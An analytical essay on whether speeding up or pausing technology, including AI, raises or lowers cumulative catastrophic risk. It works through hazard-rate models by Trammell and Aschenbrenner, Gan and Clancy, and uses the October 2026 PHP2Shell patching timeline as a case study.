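People who worry about a gap often want to slow the technology down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, under certain assumptions, slowing it down makes catastrophe more likely.

They start by assuming that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which covers both harmful and protective technology. At a given level, society may know how to engineer a virus and also how to detect it, vaccinate against it and quarantine infected people. Further progress can raise or lower the hazard rate, depending on which discoveries come next.

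Cumulative risk is normally a sum over years. But since technology passes through each level once on its way up, they can add up the same risk level by level:

X = ∫ hazard(A) × (1 ÷ speed at A) dA

For each level, the formula multiplies the hazard rate by the time society spends at that level. That time is one divided by the speed, because a society that moves through a level twice as fast spends half as long there. Speed appears nowhere else in the formula, so moving faster through any stretch lowers the risk from that stretch and doesn't change the risk from any other.

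Suppose the 20-year gap consists of 20 levels of technology, that society passes one level a year, and that the defence is the next level after them. If society moves twice as fast, it meets the same dangers in the same order but gets through them in ten years, so the cumulative risk falls from 6 per cent to 3 per cent.

People living through the acceleration would find this hard to believe, because their first ten years would be more dangerous. The cumulative risk in that period is 3 per cent at double speed and 2 per cent at normal speed, since acceleration brings society to the worst levels sooner. The benefit comes in the second ten years, when the danger is over at double speed but at its peak at normal speed. In slides for a 2025 conference talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a good reason to slow technology down, but their claim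 is about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

The same reasoning counts heavily against stopping technological development. If technology stays at one level forever, so does the hazard rate, and any steady rate eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again, and after enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

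If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves the chance of survival at zero, but a permanent one can raise it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05/A and A grows as (1+t), which makes the cumulative risk infinite. If a permanent acceleration makes A grow as (1+t)^2 instead, the cumulative risk falls to 0.05, and humanity has about a 95 per cent chance of survival.

Even where this result's assumptions hold, the benefit may be small. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology leaps forward by ten years when the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and growing by 2 per cent annually. Skipping those years raises the chance of survival by about 1 per cent of its former value, so a chance of 65 per cent becomes a little under 66.

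The other is that it matters when a catastrophe happens, as well as whether one ever does. A society that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year would certainly be destroyed in the end, but on average it would last 10,000 years. If a faster path also made catastrophe certain, but sooner, most people would choose to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in cases like this.

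### Protection on its own clock

The acceleration result assumes that protection speeds up along with everything else. In the 20-year gap, society reached the defence sooner because the defence was the next level of technology. If the defence instead arrives in year 20 however fast other technology advances, doubling the speed brings society to the most dangerous level in year 10 and leaves it there for ten more years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. The cumulative risk is 3 per cent for the first ten years and 5 per cent for the next ten. Doubling the speed therefore raises the total from 6 per cent to 8 per cent, whereas it would have lowered the total to 3 per cent if the defence had also come sooner.

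Trammell and Aschenbrenner designed their power-law example to make this point. Exposure shrinks on a fixed schedule, as (1+t)^(−2), and only the danger can accelerate. If k goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 90 per cent to zero.

A milder change also shows the effect. With k at 0.5, if the danger runs its course twice as fast while protection keeps to its old schedule, the chance of survival falls from 90 per cent to about 88. If protection also runs twice as fast, the chance rises to 95 per cent instead, so whether acceleration helps or harms depends on whether protection speeds up too.

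Some kinds of protection develop at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast the dangerous technology advances. A vaccine trial that follows volunteers for a year takes a year, however quickly other scientists are learning to design viruses, and a parliament doesn't meet more often because computer chips have become cheaper. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this assumption in a model of AI development, where safety knowledge accumulates at a constant rate per month as long as a laboratory devotes the same share of its computing power to safety research. A year of that research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. In such a model, every month of delay before AI reaches a dangerous level has some value, because more safety knowledge will have accumulated by then.

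Other kinds of protection speed up with technology. Better sequencing machines help detect new viruses, and better AI systems may help with safety research. So the model isn't enough to settle the question, and anyone making the argument has to examine which protections are needed and what limits them.

The difficulty comes from treating technology as one quantity that moves faster or slower. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work does this, and instead models a choice of direction, in which a laboratory can move computing power from capability research to safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down science as a whole. Their result about acceleration is not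 an argument against this approach, which is called differential technological development. They point out that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies either.

### Risk from taking the step

So far, all the danger has come from being at a certain level of technology. This is called state risk, and it lasts as long as society stays at that level. The danger of nuclear war is an example, since something could go wrong in each year that countries keep large arsenals.

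Transition risk is different because society incurs it once, when it develops or introduces something new. A single experiment can carry this kind of risk, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test did. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The harm came from the detonation itself, so waiting another year before the test would not have added to it.

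If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments faster doesn't change the total risk. Twenty experiments with a 0.3 per cent risk each give a cumulative risk of 6 per cent, whether scientists do them in 20 years or in five. Following a model by the economist Charles Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to Russian roulette, where the risk depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger.

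But the risk of each experiment may depend on the pace of progress. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The table shows the results for an amount of technological progress that carries a cumulative risk of 6 per cent at normal speed.

| ζ | Effect of double speed on the yearly risk | Cumulative risk at double speed |
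|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | none | 3% |
| 0.5 | multiplied by about 1.4 | 4.2% |
| 1 (fixed risk per experiment) | doubled | 6% |
| 2 | multiplied by 4 | 12% |

Society always spends half as long on the stretch. Whether that offsets the higher yearly risk depends on whether ζ is below or above 1.

ζ could be below 1 because risks that arise together can be cheaper to guard against if one safeguard covers them all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which works equally well however many experiments are under way. Safety equipment, however, has to be bought for each laboratory. The main reason to expect a value above 1 is that people have less chance to learn from one risk before taking the next. After Castle Bravo, scientists could find out why their calculations had been wrong before they designed anything else. If they had been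 testing five new designs that week, they might have made the same mistake five times. Since outpacing arguments are about people who do not have time to learn, someone who makes one probably believes that ζ is above 1 for that technology, and should say why.

Transition risk also changes how safe it is to stop. If all the risk comes from new experiments, a society that stops doing them faces none, so stopping for good is the safest course. Slowing down doesn't reduce the total risk when the risk per experiment is fixed, because a slower society still does every dangerous experiment eventually.

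### The safest speed

Most dangerous technologies involve both kinds of risk. An advanced AI system might cause a disaster when developers first switch it on, which is a transition risk, or at any time in the years that people use it, which is a state risk. Moving faster lowers the state risk but may raise the transition risk, so the best speed is somewhere between the slowest and the fastest possible.

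Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed their emphasis on this point between versions of their paper. They wrote in the 2024 abstract that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes to the risk directly. In the December 2025 abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they instead discuss the growth rate that minimises risk, which they call "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it there is a trade-off between wealth and safety. They also argue more explicitly in the new version against earlier studies that treated standing still as perfectly safe. In both versions, part of their case rests on a further model in which growing wealth makes society willing to pay for more safety.

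The new wording is an improvement because it does not suggest that faster is always better. According to a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases transition risk if risk grows more than proportionally with the rate of experiments (ζ > 1). The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

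The claim that the safest speed is above zero is much weaker than the claim that it is faster than today's. Suppose that at today's speed a stretch of technology carries a cumulative state risk of 4 per cent and a transition risk of 1 per cent, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so the total falls from 5 per cent to 4, its minimum. At four times today's speed, the total is back to 5 per cent. If the state risk is instead 1 per cent and the transition risk 4, doubling the speed raises the total to 8.5 per cent, and the safest speed is half of today's, where the total is 4 per cent.

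The newsletter 2PM overlooks this when it concludes that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" and that people must outrun risk instead of waiting. The passage it quotes rules out a permanent stop, but does not establish whether the world is now above or below the safest speed. Algebra alone cannot establish that, because the answer depends on the sizes of the two risks and the value of ζ.

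### When a pause helps

A temporary pause differs from slowing down or stopping for good, and Gan has worked out when it lowers total risk. In Gan's model of AI development, each gain in capability carries a fixed transition risk, and safety knowledge reduces both transition risk and state risk. During a pause, no new transition risk arises, and state risk continues but falls as researchers learn more. Development then resumes along the same path, with the extra knowledge.

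A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe exactly when the rate of learning, multiplied by the cumulative risk still ahead, is greater than the hazard rate during the pause. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds exposure to that hazard.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39. Gan assumes that a month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of all later risk.

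At the start, a month's pause reduces the cumulative risk ahead by about 0.119 and adds about 0.002 from standing still, so it is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 it no longer is, because the existing system has become dangerous to keep running and little of the path is left for new knowledge to make safer. The cutoff also depends on how the laboratory uses its computing power during the pause. Pausing is worthwhile until nearly month 17 if the laboratory moves computing power from capability research to safety research, but stops being worthwhile before month 15 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

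These numbers illustrate the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates. The 75 per cent figure is far higher than most, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower figure would not by itself change the months at which a pause stops helping, because it would shrink both the risk ahead and the risk of standing still proportionally. The rate of learning matters much more. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, in line with another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 40 per cent is not evidence that pauses work.

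The advantage of pausing early also depends on the assumption that what researchers learn from today's systems will still protect people from later ones. When Gan assumes that half of this knowledge becomes useless over the 18 months and that research on stronger systems is up to three times as productive, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to just after month 9. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard rate.

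## Measuring the two speeds, with software security as the example

Nobody can check the claim that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom, because neither has a unit of measurement. Counting AI laws does not solve this, because a ban on a weapon and a rule about product labels each count as one law, even though they provide different amounts of protection.

Even an exact count can be impossible to interpret. Security researchers record published software flaws in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The researcher Jerry Gamblin, quoted in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026), found that the first 100,000 entries took 18 and a half years and the 100,000 published in 2026 took 322 days. The 2026 rate is about 21 times the earlier average. A pessimist can point to the new ways into people's computers, while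 an optimist can answer that the flaws were already there and had to be found before anyone could fix them.

### Turning both sides into time

We can compare the two speeds by finding the date when a danger becomes usable and the date when protection is in place where people need it. The gap between them, in days, measures attackers and defenders in the same unit. It tells us how long the risk accumulates but not how high the risk is at any time during that period, so a 30-day gap could be trivial or disastrous.

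Choosing the two dates involves several decisions, each of which can tilt the result.

**Invention or actual use.** People often date a danger from the first demonstration that it is possible, and protection from the day most people have it, which almost always makes protection look late. Dating the danger from the first serious harm and protection from the first prototype makes protection look early. A fair comparison uses the same stage for both. The choice of stage matters a great deal for AI, where some researchers argue that the speed of the effects depends more on adoption than on invention.

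Attack and defence can each be measured at their best or in typical use. An expert team with months to spare can do things that an ordinary criminal cannot, and a defence that works in a laboratory may fail when an overworked administrator has to run it. If one highly skilled attacker could cause the whole catastrophe, the danger should be measured by what the best attackers can do. But anyone making the argument then has to give a reason to think that somebody with that much skill would want to cause it.

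Whether to measure the leading defender or the slowest depends on how harm spreads. If each victim suffers separately, the useful figure is the share of potential victims who are protected on each date. If a failure anywhere can reach everyone, the useful figure is the date when the slowest defender has protection, because no one is fully protected before then.

Defence should be judged by the harm it prevents, which is harder to observe than spending because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the protection. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a forecast that the world would spend 213 billion dollars on cyberdefence in 2025. Such a sum is not a reliable measure of protection. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that people have also read high defensive spending as a sign that attackers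 have the advantage.

### The two clocks in software

Software security is a good field for measuring the two speeds because attackers and defenders both leave dated records. The time to exploit is the number of days from the publication of a flaw to the first known attack that uses it. It is negative if the attack comes before publication. The time to patch is the number of days from the release of a fix, called a patch, to its installation. A machine is in danger from the day attackers can use the flaw until somebody installs the patch.

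Before AI models could do much of this work, attackers took about three weeks on average to turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to research from 2017 that Murphy and Stone cite. At that speed, a company that installed every patch within two weeks would often have been safe. But in a UK government survey from 2025, which Murphy and Stone also cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The share that did so may well be lower, since businesses don't always follow their policies.

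Two attacks in 2017 show the harm these delays can do. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows about two months before the WannaCry attack, which used that flaw to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. In the other attack, the makers of a program used by the credit agency Equifax announced a flaw in it on 6 March, and attackers broke into Equifax on 13 May, 68 days later. Equifax had patched its other systems within days but missed one old web application, which it shut down only on 30 July. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

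The Equifax dates measure how long one victim had before it was attacked, which may be much longer than the time to the first attack on anyone. Both cases are famous because they went badly, so they are not a fair sample of how quickly organisations patch.

An average time to patch can mislead in the other direction if it covers only patched machines, because it leaves out those that nobody will ever patch. A safer measure is the share of machines still unpatched after a fixed number of days.

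### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 per cent of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. One arises when PHP runs out of memory while setting up a request. The cleanup routine then treats half-finished data as complete.

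Developers had noticed signs of this flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the security team made decisions by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work.

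@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese account of the affair, gives the dates of what followed. The security company Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to use the flaw from 2024 to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Another company, Wiz, reported a different way on 24 August.

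AI models helped with these discoveries. Researchers at Wiz say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the attack needed a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI made such work substantially easier. People still directed the work. The consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human, building on a similar bug from 2004, decided where Calif's model should look.

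The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October, but events overtook them:

- **17 October.** Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks, logged the earliest known attempt to use the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **20 October.** Somebody leaked the flaws' catalogue numbers at about 15:00 UTC, and the PHP developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives an hour-by-hour account.
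- **21 October.** Tools named after the bug were scanning the internet by 03:59. At 07:41 a software supplier published the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. PHP released the official patches at 14:00.
- **22 October.** German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-in, despite millions of attempts, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports.
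- **24 October.** Honeypots recorded the first confirmed break-in, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.
- **26 October.** The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are using. There was still no mass exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

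Later reports filled in some of what nobody knew on 26 October. In TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the security company Dream describes a campaign that began on 23 October and broke into 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. By mid-November, ITPro was reporting millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The confirmed count could still rise, because investigators often confirm a break-in weeks or months after it happens.

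The number of attempts is a poor measure of danger. Fastly, which filters web traffic, stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the bug, and about a third of them were labelled as defensive checks. Defenders had also been sharing two patterns for recognising the attack, but in the hour Fastly examined, over 98 per cent of the traffic matching each came from attacks on a different flaw in other software.

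Patching speeds varied widely. The hosting company Webglobe told Lupa.cz that it had updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, on PHP services that reveal their version number. Nearly a week after the release, only about a quarter of these services had a fixed version and 32.5 million did not. On 19 November more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Censys data in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

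The same records therefore give very different gaps, depending on which dates someone chooses:

| Protection counts as in place when | Days after the first reported working attack (11 August) | Days after the first known attempt (17 October) | Days after the first confirmed break-in (24 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP releases the patches and Webglobe installs them (21 October) | 71 | 4 | −3 |
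| Half of the exposed servers have the patch (after 19 November) | more than 100 | more than 33 | more than 26 |

Depending on which dates are used, protection came three days early or more than three months late. August is probably too early a starting date, since the researchers who had a working attack were keeping it secret. Late October may be too late, because a decoy can record only the attacks that reach it. For a typical server, protection seems to have arrived at least several weeks after the danger did.

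Even so, an unpatched server was not necessarily an easy target. An attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also gave all its customers filters against the known forms of the attack. Some Linux suppliers fix old versions of PHP without changing the version number, so Censys would have counted some safe servers as vulnerable. It may also have missed some vulnerable ones, because more than 60 million services do not reveal their version.

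### Who benefits when both sides improve

AI models helped the people who found the PHP flaws, and they can help attackers find others. Whether this makes people safer depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend or achieve to cancel a given effort by an attacker. In land warfare, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Lohn finds no consensus that attackers have the advantage in computer security, though many people believe they do. People use the term for money spent, damage done, inconvenience and the temptation to attack, and these measures may not all favour the same side. Estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

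In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a more useful question, which was how the balance changes when both sides invest more. As Murphy and Stone explain the result, extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides are investing little, and defenders when both are investing a lot. The defender has to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker can use any that remain. But if the software doesn't change, it contains a limited number of flaws, and a defender who works hard enough can eventually remove them all.

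A small model makes the reversal easier to see. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability d. Then:

expected number of usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d)

If the program has ten flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them, the results are:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
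|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

The two sides stay equally skilled throughout, yet the danger rises steeply and then falls. If AI improves both sides' searches equally, a bad period could end without anyone slowing the attackers down. How bad that period is depends on how long the two sides remain at the skill levels in the middle of the table.

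Unlike the software in the model, real software keeps changing, and each change can add flaws, even one meant to improve security. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the PHP developers fixed 18 more flaws on 19 November, seven of them critical. The developers may be working through a limited stock of flaws, or there may be far more still to find. Repeated audits of the same code could show that the stock is limited, if each found fewer old flaws than the last.

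The more serious problem is that the model assumes the defender always responds, and Murphy and Stone argue that a large share of companies do not. These companies, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", have old software and few security staff, and they install patches late. If such a company stays at 10 per cent while attackers improve from 10 to 90, the expected number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to 8.1. Better research by others may not help the company either, because attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw is. A company that doesn't install the patch can then be in more danger than before.

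Murphy and Stone think that many of these firms have escaped so far because there were too few skilled attackers to go after them all. AI removes that limit by doing much of the attackers' work. Equifax is good evidence that such firms respond slowly, because an audit had identified the faults in its patching years before the break-in, and the company had not acted on the recommendations. Murphy and Stone's prediction of a dramatic rise in attacks is harder to assess. PHP2Shell brought an enormous number of attempts against millions of unpatched machines, but few confirmed break-ins in the first month. This fits their view that attacks are becoming easy to launch, but it also suggests that such attacks can still be unlikely to succeed.

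### From lost data to lost civilisation

Reported losses should rise if attackers are gaining on defenders, but they also rise when more business moves online or when victims report more, so a rising total would be weak evidence by itself. Losses as a share of the value that depends on computers would be a better measure. Attackers' income is no substitute because it can be far smaller than the damage. WannaCry caused more than four billion dollars of damage and brought in only about 250,000 dollars in ransom.

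Lohn describes the financial damage from cyberattacks as substantial but the military effects as more limited, and notes that many researchers consider the effects of such attacks small and reversible. Equifax lost its chief executive and agreed to pay at least 380 million dollars in compensation, then rebuilt its security division and continued operating. During the PHP emergency, London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took their websites offline as a precaution. The shutdowns were disruptive but let these organizations wait for protection, whereas a population can't be taken offline during an epidemic.

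The record of software flaws is good evidence that protection can arrive late (premise 2) and that somebody will try to take advantage (premise 4). It doesn't support the claims that the harm will reach everyone (premise 5) and that nobody will recover (premise 6). Society has lived with unpatched computers for decades, so an argument that moved straight from those computers to extinction would wrongly imply that extinction should already have happened.

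A defender of the existential argument could reply that computers control other things, and Lohn says that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain. That is fair, but the argument then depends on the domain where the disaster would happen. Someone who fears that hackers will steal the design of a lethal virus still has to show that people could make the virus, that it would reach everyone and that protection would come too late. The dates for software are not evidence on those questions, and the balance between attack and defence may be different too. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that even a single AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

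## Testing whether protection speeds up as danger grows

The third premise of an outpacing argument is that protection will not speed up enough once the danger shows, and whether the argument succeeds often depends on this premise. People who see a danger growing often respond by speeding up protection. A forecast that extends separate trends for danger and protection into the future leaves out this response, because it assumes that neither trend affects the other.

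Suppose the need for protection rises by 10 units a year, and each year society closes a fifth of the existing gap between need and protection. Starting from no gap, the gap is 10 after one year, 18 after two and about 24 after three. If it kept growing at the average rate of those three years, it would be more than 160 after 20 years. Instead it is about 49, because its growth slows as it approaches 50, the level at which society closes as much each year as the danger adds.

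People can also respond to growing danger but too weakly to keep up with it. If the need for protection grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 10 units, the same society ends up meeting two-thirds of it. The unmet third also grows by 10 per cent a year, without limit. Showing that people respond therefore only partly answers the premise.

An induced response is extra protection that people add because the danger has grown or because they have noticed it. Protection that would have come anyway, such as air filters that landlords install because tenants dislike smoke, does not count. The trigger matters as much as the strength of the response, because a response that begins only after people have died depends on smaller disasters coming first.

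### Evidence that people respond

Medical research gives some of the best evidence of induced response. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) collects several examples. In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health divided its money among 107 categories of disease roughly in line with the deaths each one caused. This pattern came from many separate decisions by legislators, lobbyists, grant managers and scientists, though no rule required it.

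Funding usually changes slowly, but it can move fast in a crisis. Between 1980 and 2010, the institute for infectious diseases grew far more than the other institutes, with large increases in the 1980s because of AIDS and in the 2000s because officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers concerned covid-19, and researchers began even more clinical trials than one would expect from the disease's potential death toll.

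Most of this was a reaction to deaths that were already happening. The bioterrorism money is more relevant to existential risk, since officials spent it preparing for attacks they expected. Scientists also acted early on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning about it and publicly gave up the work.

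These examples show an increase in effort, which is easier to achieve than an increase in protection. The PHP developers settled on a fix only after researchers showed them attacks that worked. That was an induced response, but millions of servers were still unpatched a month after the release.

Clancy also points to slower changes in rich countries. Health takes a growing share of research spending, the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and governments and companies now spend much more on research into alternative energy. These trends are only correlations, but they fit an economic theory that people buy more safety as they get richer.

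### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without policy left open whether the hazard rate would ever fall. In a second model, they give a reason it might, even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous.

Let A be the most that a society could consume with its technology, and x the fraction of this that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or by paying people to watch for epidemics. With the numbers Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as an illustration:

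hazard rate = 0.00012 × A × x²

If people always consume everything they can, x is 1 and the hazard rate rises in proportion to technology. If they consume half of what they could, the hazard rate is a quarter as high at any given level of technology. Because consumption, C, equals A × x, the formula can also be written as 0.00012 × C² ÷ A. A society that kept its consumption constant and put all its growth into safety would therefore become safer as its technology advanced.

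A planner chooses x each year to maximize welfare over time, discounting future welfare by 2 per cent a year. The planner has no special concern for the distant future. Welfare in a given year is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), so consumption of 4 gives a welfare of 1, consumption of 16 gives 1.5, and welfare never exceeds 2.

Raising consumption by 1 per cent adds 0.01/√C to this year's welfare. It also raises the hazard rate by about 2 per cent, because x is squared in the formula. If V is the value of everything civilisation still has ahead of it, the expected loss is 0.02 × hazard rate × V. The planner balances the gain against the loss, which gives:

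hazard rate = 1 ÷ (2 × V × √C)

In this example, V rises towards a ceiling of 100 while consumption, C, keeps growing. So once V is close to its ceiling, the planner halves the hazard rate each time consumption quadruples. The planner does this because rich people gain little from consuming more and have a great deal to lose.

In a poorer society, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up none of it. The hazard rate then grows by 2 per cent a year, as fast as technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest starting the simulation in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. They choose the numbers so that the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year. The rate peaks at about 0.18 per cent around 2049 and then declines. In the long run, the fraction of potential output that people consume shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year, but consumption still grows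 by 0.8 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists call the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer the "environmental Kuznets curve". If the world follows such a curve, humanity is in a time of perils because people are already rich enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay for much safety.

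In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. Only about a twelfth of the remaining risk comes before the hazard rate peaks. The rest comes during the decline, when the rate eventually falls by just 0.4 per cent a year and takes over 170 years to halve. People who saw the rate start to fall would be past the period of highest annual risk, but nearly all the total risk would still be ahead of them.

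The hopeful result needs two conditions. First, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as consumption grows. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly it falls, and survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from the economic literature. Second, safety spending must be able to offset the growth of danger without driving consumption to zero. They assume it can, since otherwise no policy could save a society that wanted to keep consuming.

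### The head start of large organisations

Clancy offers a reason for optimism that does not depend on wise planning. New technologies tend to be expensive, so governments and large companies can use them before small groups can. Groups that want to harm others are usually small, because most people do not want to. The atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons.

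Suppose large organisations have A technological capabilities, and this number grows at a rate of g a year. Small groups get each capability T years later, so they have A ÷ (1+g)^T. Of all capabilities, a share s is safe and a share o is offensive. If large organisations use the safe ones for defence and only small groups use the offensive ones, then:

safe ÷ offensive = (s × A) ÷ (o × A ÷ (1+g)^T) = (s/o) × (1+g)^T

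A cancels out, and the ratio rises with g. When science moves faster, large organisations learn more during the T years before small groups catch up. This holds even if most discoveries are dangerous.

Clancy puts the usual delay between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it at about 20 years, which can serve as a rough value for T. At 2 per cent growth, (1.02)^20 is 1.49, and at 4 per cent, (1.04)^20 is 2.19, so doubling the speed of science would improve the ratio by 47 per cent.

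But AI might give small groups some of the capabilities that only large organisations used to have. If they gain a fraction x of what they were missing (this x has nothing to do with the one in the previous model), substituting into the same ratio gives:

safe ÷ offensive = (s/o) ÷ ((1 − x) ÷ (1+g)^T + x)

The final term has to be x. Clancy's appendix appears to print a 1 there, but then the formula would not give the original ratio when x is zero. The table shows what to multiply s/o by when T is 20.

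| Fraction of the missing capabilities that AI gives to small groups | 2% growth | 4% growth | Gain from doubling growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.19 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.96 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

Faster science still helps whenever x is below 1, as Clancy says, but it helps much less. The multiplier can never exceed 1/x, however fast science grows. If AI closes half of the difference, for example, growth can at most double s/o.

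AI could instead shorten the delay. With a five-year delay and 4 per cent growth, the multiplier is 1.22, lower than the 1.49 from a 20-year delay and 2 per cent growth. Faster growth can therefore leave defenders worse off if technology also spreads faster.

The ratio helps show whether these changes favour attack or defence, but it is a poor measure of safety. It counts capabilities without weighting them by power, though a single virus with no countermeasure could do more harm than a hundred useful defences prevent. It also leaves out attacks by states. Under steady growth, the ratio stays constant while the number of offensive capabilities rises, so the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall towards zero.

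Clancy expects the benefit to be small in practice. A programme that brought science forward by a year would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2 per cent to reduce the overall risk, but a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 per cent.

### Why governments might not follow the model

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the wealth argument one of the best reasons for believing in a time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* gives several objections to it. He was criticising a version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, in which risk grew with consumption. Thorstad points out that the people most worried about extinction mainly fear engineered pathogens and AI. Those dangers come from technology, so they could grow even if consumption fell, for example if people learned how to make a worse virus.

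He also doubts that moving workers and scientists into safety work always makes the world safer. To be fully safe from asteroids, for example, people would need a way to deflect large ones. But anyone who can push an asteroid away from the earth may also be able to push one towards it, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose deflection research for that reason.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The first objection no longer applies, because technology raises the hazard rate directly in the new model. The second still applies in part, because although the new model does not require a separate safety sector, it still assumes that giving up enough consumption will always produce enough safety. The asteroid example casts doubt on that assumption.

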